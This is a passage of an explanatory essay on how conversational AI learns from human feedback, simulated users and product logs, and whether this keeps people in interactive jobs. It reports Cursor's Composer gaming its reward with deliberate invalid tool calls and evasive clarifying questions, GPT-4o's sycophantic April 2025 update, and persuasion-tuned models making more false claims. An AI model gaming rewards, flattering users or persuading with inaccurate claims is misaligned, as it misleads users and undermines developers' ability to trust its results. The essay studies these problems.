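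The delay in measuring lasting changes of opinion matters more. When the researchers contacted participants from the first study again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The reward model learned from opinions people gave straight after the conversation, and nobody has tested whether the replies it picks change minds for longer. Training it on lasting changes would have meant waiting a month for the data and getting participants to return.

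The objective was also only partly fuzzy. A program can't tell from a transcript whether it will change someone's mind, but it can subtract one of the person's ratings from the other. Whether the persuasion was fair is much fuzzier, and the reward model did not learn to predict that. Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the Llama models. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Lying doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. Packing more claims into each conversation did make models more persuasive, and the errors seem to come from that.

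An AI judge could help with that part of the goal. The researchers used one to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating from two professional fact-checkers. A developer could subtract points for false claims during training without using more of the participants' time. A penalty for pressuring people, or for leaving them with a view they later regret, would be harder to add.

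All the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding political conversations by choice. A shop or a bank can involve its customers at no extra cost, because they contact it anyway. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trained models on a fixed set of user conversations, predicts major gains from letting a deployed model keep learning from its users. Those users would be taking part in the model's experiments while trying to get something done.

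## Simulated people and records of real conversations

A developer who can't recruit enough people to talk to a policy can have a user simulator play the customer, pupil or patient, or can release the policy in a product and learn from its conversations with users. A simulator supplies P, the other person's next message. Records of use contain real messages and also some evidence about R, the reward.

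### Playing the customer

The simplest simulator is a chatbot with instructions. A developer might tell it to play a customer who wants to return a lamp, has lost the receipt and dislikes long messages. To simulate a patient, the developer would list symptoms and specify which ones to mention only if asked. The policy isn't given these instructions, so it has to infer what the person wants from the conversation.

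A developer who has records of real conversations can instead fine-tune a language model on them. The model learns to write the user's side of the conversation, rather than the assistant's side as chatbots normally do. Its input is the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted.

The policy then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the simulator in place of the game program. The policy and the simulator exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit. An AI judge or a program scores the result, and an algorithm such as GRPO adjusts the policy. Because the developer can restart a simulated conversation at any point, the policy can try all eight explanations of fractions on the same pupil.

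Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used such restarts to correct a weakness of feedback on single replies. A clarifying question tends to lose to an immediate answer, even if asking would have saved the user three rounds of corrections. They therefore scored each reply by what came after it. A simulator based on GPT-4o-mini continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward was the average, over several continuations, of

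task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score.

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The constant λ sets how heavily the length of the conversation counts, and an AI judge gives up to 1 point for qualities such as engagement. Suppose an immediate draft leads to a task score of 0.5, a length penalty of 0.6 and a judge's score of 0.5, while a question about tone leads to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. The draft earns 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the question earns 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.9.

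In simulated conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 16.5 per cent of hard maths problems, up from 11 per cent. The researchers then had 201 online workers write documents using either this model or one without this training. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

### Which simulator is worth practising with

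In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, keeping everything else the same, including the two AI judges that supplied the reward. Some simulators only had instructions. Others were language models that the researchers had fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real people and ChatGPT.

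The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, where 50 per cent means no improvement. AI judges decided the results on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The live test had 283 participants.

| Practice partner | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with instructions | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real user's opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
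| Chatbot with a personality, such as impatience | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Larger fine-tuned model | 75.0% | Not tested |

The assistant that practised with the simplest chatbot earned higher rewards during training, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. Every assistant was trained with the same reward function, so the unrealistic partner must have caused the failure. Larger fine-tuned models were better partners than smaller ones, but size made no clear improvement in chatbots that were only given instructions. The choice of partner mattered most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no reliable difference in maths or coding.

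The AI judges also rated the assistant more favourably than people did. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant scored 18 points above 50 per cent on WildBench and 8 points above it in the live test.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with a simulated user that had only instructions, and the model did better with real people. Their reward was designed to make the model ask questions, which may help with almost any partner, and reference documents gave it a definite result to train toward.

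### Where simulated people differ from real ones

Simulators tend to be too polite and too forthcoming. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same AI agent serving them all. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Simulators often gave every detail at the start, and when something went wrong they were more likely to suggest another approach than to complain. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

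Better instructions may not make a simulator more like people overall. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, then tested the simulator on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants are worse at simulating users, and trained models to play users. In simulated coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when a chatbot was instructed to play the user and 57.4 per cent when one of these trained models did. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) interprets the drop as a sign that overly cooperative simulators had been hiding assistants' weaknesses.

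But an agent will also fail more often if the simulated customer plays its role badly. Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of fine-tuned model and found that it resembled people less than most general-purpose models did. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. This need not contradict the results of Suh and colleagues, because a simulator in open conversation can wander off topic, as real users do, while a customer returning a lamp has to keep to a precise set of facts.

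A simulator can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others, which an average doesn't show. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of attempts with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates were wrong by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among the younger adults compared across countries, the error was 13 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indians.

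The errors went in both directions. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulator, and 39 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed 60 per cent of the time in simulation. These figures are rough because each level of difficulty had just three tasks. In a separate test on all 115 shop tasks, changing only the language model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 per cent.

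Both studies probably understate the gap, because their participants were also playing customers from a script. Someone whose own money is at stake may be less patient.

### Practice without an objective

Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, the developer has to decide what counts as a good conversation. The simulator predicts what a person would write next, and people write "thanks" after bad advice as well as good. Wu and colleagues based their objective on reference answers and an AI judge. Suh and colleagues used AI judges that could read the summary of the user's aim, which was hidden from the assistant.

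Simulated customers tend to give higher ratings than people do, so a developer can't substitute their ratings for human ones. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the questionnaire that participants had answered. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55 per cent of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18 per cent for the overall experience. The tasks' automatic check, which tests whether the database ends up in the right state, was no substitute for participants' judgments either. Participants thought that 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check had succeeded, and that a third of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded.

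*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes simulators that assess every reply during the conversation, and uses these assessments as the reward for training an assistant. A hidden bias in such a simulator could be hard to find. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulator altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and ranking, but three existing sets of simulator tests did not detect it.

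The problem is worst in teaching. A language model that plays a pupil who can't add fractions can add them. If it writes in its sixth message that it now understands, that may only be because such conversations usually go that way. A test at the end wouldn't show whether the teaching worked, since the model could have passed it at the start.

### Signals that users leave behind

Real users have their own aims, and a product records some evidence of whether it met them. *Explicit* signals, such as a thumbs-up, are feedback that users give on purpose. *Implicit* signals are actions, such as accepting an edit, rephrasing a question or leaving, that users take for other reasons.

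Explicit approval is rare. Researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, with nothing new | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

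Users corrected or clarified about 21 times as often as they praised. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of messages were further attempts with feedback, probably because satisfied users had already left. But a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up.

The people who press a feedback button are also not typical readers. Suppose a plain answer pleases 90 per cent of its 10,000 readers, and a flattering one pleases 70 per cent of another 10,000. Suppose also that 1 per cent of pleased readers press thumbs-up for the plain answer and 4 per cent do for the flattering one, while 2 per cent of displeased readers press thumbs-down for either. The plain answer gets 90 ups and 20 downs, and the flattering one gets 280 ups and 60 downs. If each up counts as 1 and each down as −1, the total reward is 70 for the plain answer and 220 for the flattering one, so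 training would favour the answer that pleased fewer people.

Training on records of past replies also requires a carefully chosen objective, as Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University explains. Suppose a log contains one answer to each of two requests, with rewards of 1 and 0.1, and let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities that the policy gives those answers again. The obvious objective, π₁ + 0.1π₂, is highest when both probabilities are 1, so training would make the policy always repeat the bad answer. Dividing the objective by π₁ + π₂ solves this, because the result is highest when π₂ is zero.

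### Turning complaints into comparisons

A log holds only one answer to each message, but DPO needs two. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes two ways to get a pair. When a user tried again with feedback, such as a request for statistics, a model rewrote the earlier answer to follow the feedback. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. For other requests, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst for that user, based on a summary of the user's past conversations.

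Ten people each judged 50 replies. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6 per cent of the time, and preferred the model trained on the reward model's choices to the original 74 per cent of the time. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

Without filtering, however, the feedback was of little use. Training on all the rewrites raised the model's win rate in an automatic test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when reward models had filtered out the poor ones. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the human preferences used earlier to train those reward models.

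To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers also replaced its answers with new ones from Llama. This paired each complaint about a ChatGPT answer with a Llama answer that may not have had the same fault.

### Cursor's accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, a code editor, trains on its users' reactions while they work. The figures that follow are the company's own. As a programmer types, a feature called Tab suggests the next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

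0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The policy therefore gets a higher expected reward by staying silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. The reward also depends on how a rejection is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open imitation of Cursor's system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds, so an interruption such as a phone call can also count as a rejection.

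Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a new version and collect the data for the next update in one and a half to two hours. At two hours a round, the 313 rounds of Google DeepMind's 2026 algorithm would take 26 days. Cursor's updated Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If it had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted about the same number (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement was mostly that it interrupted them less.

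In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they can release a new version every five hours. In tests on users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The researchers chose real users over simulated ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

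Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

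Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in a live product, because users are trying to get things done. This is convincing for code, since Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but less so when users like the faulty behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The new version flattered people and also agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

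OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose the total reward is the main signal plus w times the rating signal, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher on ratings. The honest answer's total is 0.4 points higher when w is 0.2, but raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

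OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on automatic tests, but these did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but that trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

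Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's initial statement, promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight than immediate reactions. That should help, but it brings back the delay that makes counselling and teaching slow to learn from.

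The episode is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading signal in both training and testing. It doesn't show how much of the change was caused by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Savings, distortions and consent

Simulators replace people in practice conversations, which made up most of the participation time in the earlier estimates. A policy can hold a million simulated conversations without tiring anyone, and a dismissive reply to a simulated client hurts nobody. But the policy may learn behavior that suits only unusually polite and articulate customers, so a developer still needs people for the final check, though far fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and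 hard.

Using records of real conversations avoids the cost of recruiting and paying people. The messages are real, but the signals favour whatever pleases users immediately, and they come only from people who chose the product and kept using it. The method also still takes users' time. A user who explains for the third time what they meant is giving unpaid feedback, and Cursor's users may encounter several versions of a model in one day. Only a company that already has many users can learn this way, and its product must be good enough to keep them while it learns.

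The best simulators depend on such records too. The people in WildChat agreed to let researchers record and publish their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. The service ran on Hugging Face, a website popular with programmers, so they were not representative of the public. The conversations behind the fine-tuned simulator date from April 2023 to May 2024, and people may write differently to newer assistants.

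Asking for consent also changes who is in the data. Volunteers for an early test are likely to be enthusiasts, and a hospital or law firm may forbid any training on its conversations. Counselling clients also have strong reasons to refuse, so a developer has few counselling conversations to train on directly or to use for fine-tuning a realistic simulated client.

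## Does the need for human time keep people in interactive jobs?

A machine that learned to tutor or sell by practising on people would take up a great deal of their time. This suggests an argument that jobs made up of dealing with other people are safer from automation than, say, programming. It has five premises:

1. Many interactive jobs have fuzzy objectives, so only people can tell whether an attempt went well.
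2. A policy needs a great many judged attempts to become as good as a competent person.
3. People will not give that much time, either as judges or as the other party.
4. No AI judge, rubric, simulated customer or record of past conversations captures the objective well enough to take their place.
5. Without this training, machines are not good enough to do the job instead of a person.

If all five are true of a job, people will keep it. They may be true of marriage counselling and false of selling phone contracts, so each job has to be considered separately. If a machine were already good enough at the job, the first four would not matter.

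### Acemoglu's hard-to-learn tasks

Daron Acemoglu presents the strongest published version of the argument in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He argues that the early evidence of AI's benefits comes from easy-to-learn tasks and will not carry over to hard ones. A task is hard to learn if the right decision depends on many details of the context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Calming a customer whose funeral flowers went to the wrong address is hard to learn in this sense, while resetting a customer's password is easy.

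A fuzzy objective also lacks a measure that a program can compute. The five-premise argument goes further than Acemoglu's because it includes people supplying that measure by judging attempts. The question is then whether they will judge enough attempts.

Acemoglu used the distinction to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out his formula and then put their own numbers into it:

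ten-year gain = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | Aghion and Bunel, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
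| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel took their exposure figure from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of their separate tasks. They raised the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective because computing costs have been falling by about 22 per cent a year, a decline not included in Acemoglu's figure. They also checked their result against the effects of past technologies. Annual growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI does for productivity what electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matches the digital technology of the late 1990s in the United States.

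Other estimates are also far above Acemoglu's. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his figure of about 0.06 points a year with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8, which is based on records of what people do with Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, but it used the same accounting framework as Acemoglu.

None of this tests the idea of hard-to-learn tasks. Acemoglu's published paper estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Allowing for hard tasks brings that below 0.53 per cent, a reduction of only about a fifth. Most of the tenfold gap between his estimate and his critics' comes from disagreement about how many tasks AI affects and how many of those are worth automating. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about hard tasks and still expect a large gain in productivity.

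Recent data on total output also cannot show whether gains from AI came from programmers or from call centres, because output would rise in the same way in either case. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees the start of measurable gains in revised US figures for 2025, though he wants several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review updated in March 2026, also finds signs of AI's effect in the new figures.

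Acemoglu has hardly changed his mind. In June 2026 he told Fortune that he expected a gain of about 0.55 per cent over a decade, and that most research on AI and productivity still covered easy, well-defined tasks. He also thinks current models can't read a room and fail where human judgement is most valuable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

David Autor, a labour economist who has often worked with Acemoglu, is more optimistic about what machines can learn. Older computers needed explicit rules, so they could not do work that relies on tacit knowledge. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI is unreliable with facts and rules but good at learning tacit knowledge from examples. The tacit skills he lists include telling a joke and making a persuasive argument, and researchers have since directly tested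 how well AI can persuade.

### Results that a company can count

Some interactive work produces a result that a program can record, such as whether a customer calls back about the same fault, whether a pupil passes an exam, or how much money a fundraiser brings in. In these jobs, people are not the only source of information about success. But the record is incomplete. For example, it doesn't show whether a customer who
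 didn't call back had the fault fixed or gave up.

A company can use a small sample to estimate how many failures its record counts as successes. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 customers don't call back within a week. A reviewer reads 200 of those 8,000 conversations and finds that the customer gave up in 30 of them, or 15 per cent. That suggests about 1,200 of the 8,000 apparent successes were failures. At five minutes per conversation, the reading takes about 17 hours. The company can then train a model to recognise conversations in which the customer gives up, and subtract points for those conversations. People still define success, but they don't have to judge every attempt.

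Counselling fits Acemoglu's definition much better. A client may feel worse after a session that helped, and two clients with the same symptoms may want different things from treatment. A questionnaire can record symptoms, but a counsellor who trained only to lower clients' scores on it might steer them away from painful subjects they need to discuss. Tutoring falls between counselling and customer service, because an exam measures part of what a good tutor does.

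### What 100,000 hours would cost

By the earlier estimate, collecting 200,000 comparisons of 15-minute conversations would take 100,000 hours of people's time. A new sales agent needs far less practice because she has been talking to people since early childhood. Pre-training on text gives a language model a similar head start, so it only has to learn from feedback what makes one competent conversation better than another.

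Even the full 100,000 hours would be affordable for many jobs. The pay rates in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* give a realistic range: £12 an hour for online workers, £30 for champion debaters and £140 for professional fundraisers. A developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies of the policy, so the cost per hour of work falls as the copies do more of it:

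| People paid | Cost of 100,000 hours | Cost per hour if the copies work 1 million hours | Cost per hour if they work 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | £1.2 million | £1.20 | 1.2p |
| Champion debaters | £3 million | £3 | 3p |
| Professional fundraisers | £14 million | £14 | 14p |

One million hours is a year's work for 500 people, and 100 million is a year's work for 50,000. A call centre with 1,000 staff works 100,000 hours in two and a half weeks. The table leaves out computing and engineering costs, but it shows that the price of human time protects jobs in large occupations very little, though it protects those in small ones better. If only 500 people in the world do a job, and only highly paid experts can help train a machine for it, the training costs £14 for each hour of the first year's work, and a developer may decide that the market is too small.

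People also seem willing to supply the hours if paid. If Mercor's figures are right, its contractors provide 100,000 hours in about three days. The persuasion trial used roughly 4,000 hours of conversation, and many participants came back for several sessions. The human persuaders often held conversations back to back and did not become less persuasive as they went on. So people will give enough time for short conversations that any adult can take part in.

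Spending more money helps less when each attempt takes weeks. Ten rounds of training on a 12-week course of lessons take more than two years if each round has to wait for the results of the last. By then, developers will probably have replaced the model they started with. They could reuse the records of the lessons with a newer model, but those records would show how pupils responded to the old model.

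Feedback time also can't be spread over many copies if every client wants something different. Suppose a policy needs 20 hours of a client's own feedback before it can serve that client for 30 hours. Adding a million clients would not reduce those 20 hours. A human counsellor has to get to know each client too, so the policy is at a disadvantage only if it learns more slowly than she does.

When a developer can combine several imperfect substitutes for people, the claim that nothing can stand in for them is too strong. A simulated customer can provide practice, a database can show whether the order arrived, an AI judge can check the facts, and people can test the result. All of these have the faults described earlier, and a policy trained with them may be worse than one trained on people. But the policy only has to be good enough, at a low enough price, to replace a worker. Substitutes help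 least in counselling, where few clients will allow anyone to train on their conversations and no database records whether the counsellor succeeded.

### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran the persuasion trial to test whether machines are already good enough at one kind of interactive work. In the first three of their four studies, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

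The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The best in most groups won up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned a per-conversation bonus that increased with their success relative to the AI. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and had three weeks to prepare. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change of opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
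|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the positions a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

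Even the most persuasive individual, a coached debater, moved opinions less than AI did, by an estimated 9.9 points compared with 13.9. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

Coaching helped the debaters surprisingly little. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, an increase that could be due to chance.

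The AI models were commercial ones, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, with no special training for the task. They were instructed to persuade by providing information. That strategy came from the 2025 study with nearly 77,000 participants, so human time did help to find it. But once researchers knew what worked, they could describe it to newer models in a written prompt, without more practice on people. This is strong evidence against the premise that a machine needs much task-specific training before it can match a person.

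Much of AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7), and its factual claims fell from 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

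This matters for work done by phone, because speaking 294 words takes about two minutes and few people would listen that long in silence. A voice system might therefore lose most of AI's advantage in text. Even then, if the result carried over to speech, the system would match some of the world's best debaters, which is more than most sales jobs require. The trial did not test speech, and the canvassers may be better in person than in a chat window. They also could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

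Changing someone's opinion is different from making a sale, so the fourth study measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines lack the social skills for the job, though a text chat doesn't test the ability to read people in person.

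Donating part of a £1 bonus is a small decision, and the participants were survey volunteers paid to have the conversation. A street fundraiser first has to get a stranger to stop, which the trial didn't test.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from the first three studies for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading hardly matters for a one-off sale, but it matters a lot in a job like tutoring, where the effect has to last. The human persuaders' effects lasted no better, so fading gives an employer no reason to prefer them.

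The trial is weaker evidence about fuzzy objectives, because persuasion can be measured with a number. A company would also want its sales agent to be honest, and the participants were poor judges of honesty. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A developer who asked customers to rate an agent's honesty would learn little from even a million ratings. Checking the claims would help much more, and a program with web access can do part of the checking.

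### Helping a worker and replacing one

Much of the evidence about AI in interactive jobs concerns tools that help a worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied software that suggested replies to staff at an American customer service company as they chatted with customers. Aghion and Bunel report that the productivity of staff with the tool rose by 14 per cent in the first month, and that the gain levelled off at around 25 per cent after three months. Staff could reject bad suggestions, so the result doesn't show how the software would have done alone.

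A tool that only helps staff can still reduce the number of jobs. Workers who are 25 per cent more productive can handle the same number of enquiries in 80 per cent of the time, so a company with 100 agents would need only 80. If cheaper service brought in 25 per cent more enquiries, it would need all 100 again. Autor expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, in which case the company might leave 20 positions unfilled. The scarcity of human feedback has little to do with any of these outcomes, since the tool is already good enough to help.

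Replacing a whole job is harder than automating one task because a job contains many tasks. According to Digital Today, Acemoglu cites X-ray technicians, who handle 30 tasks, and argues that AI agents supplement particular tasks more than they take over jobs. He also says studies have not yet shown a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. Fortune, however, describes a study by Brynjolfsson that found AI was already hurting workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations. Both could be right if companies are hiring fewer beginners but keeping their experienced staff.

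Autor thinks AI's main role will be to advise, coach and alert people who make decisions. He hopes this will let workers such as nurses do some of the work now reserved for doctors, but he describes this as a choice societies could make, not a forecast. When he compares AI to a calculator or a chainsaw, he also assumes that a skilled person is using it, but the AI persuaders needed no such person once their instructions were written.

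Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, offers another explanation of why companies keep people. In a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), he asks why customer service still needs people to make decisions when models can solve very difficult mathematics. He observes that companies let AI answer customers' questions but keep people in charge of expensive decisions. He argues that training on human preferences teaches a model to satisfy the person it is talking to, whereas an unattended system has to make correct decisions and estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

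A company that lets a model pay refunds needs the model's confidence to be accurate. Suppose that a wrongly paid refund costs the company £200 and that having an employee decide costs £5. If the model assigns probability p to the customer being owed the money, paying automatically has an expected cost of £200 × (1 − p). The company should let the model pay when p is above 97.5 per cent and otherwise pass the case to the employee. But if the model assigns 99 per cent in cases where it is right only 80 per cent of the time, each automatic payment loses an average of £40, and the company will keep the employee even if the model is pleasant to deal with.

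If Almeida is right, more human judging time might not remove the need for people, because raters may prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know". He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company, TypeSafe, trains models differently, and he presented no reliability results in the talk. The effect of preference training is also mixed, since InstructGPT made up fewer facts than the model it started from, according to the write-up. His distinction is still useful, because a refund has a correct answer that the company can check later. The cost of errors keeps the employee in that job, and the company can reduce those errors with its own records instead of new human judgements.

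### Other reasons for people to stay

People might keep some interactive jobs even if training took no human time, because some clients want a person. A widow may want a counsellor who has also lost people, which a machine can't offer however good its replies are. The persuasion trial can't measure this preference because participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. Its researchers cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but being persuaded by a message is different from choosing who to confide in.

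Legal responsibility is another reason people stay in these jobs. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, even a better model can only draft it. A legislature could change that rule without anyone collecting new comparisons, or keep it after machines had become more accurate than doctors. Companies may also want a person to be answerable for a decision, so that an angry customer or a court has someone to question.

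Trust often depends on a shared history. The persuaders and participants in the trial were strangers, and the researchers warn that AI's lead may not hold over people who already know their audience, such as a doctor writing to her own patients. An insurance broker who has handled a family's claims for 20 years has an advantage that neither a newly hired broker nor an AI has, however much data the AI was trained on.
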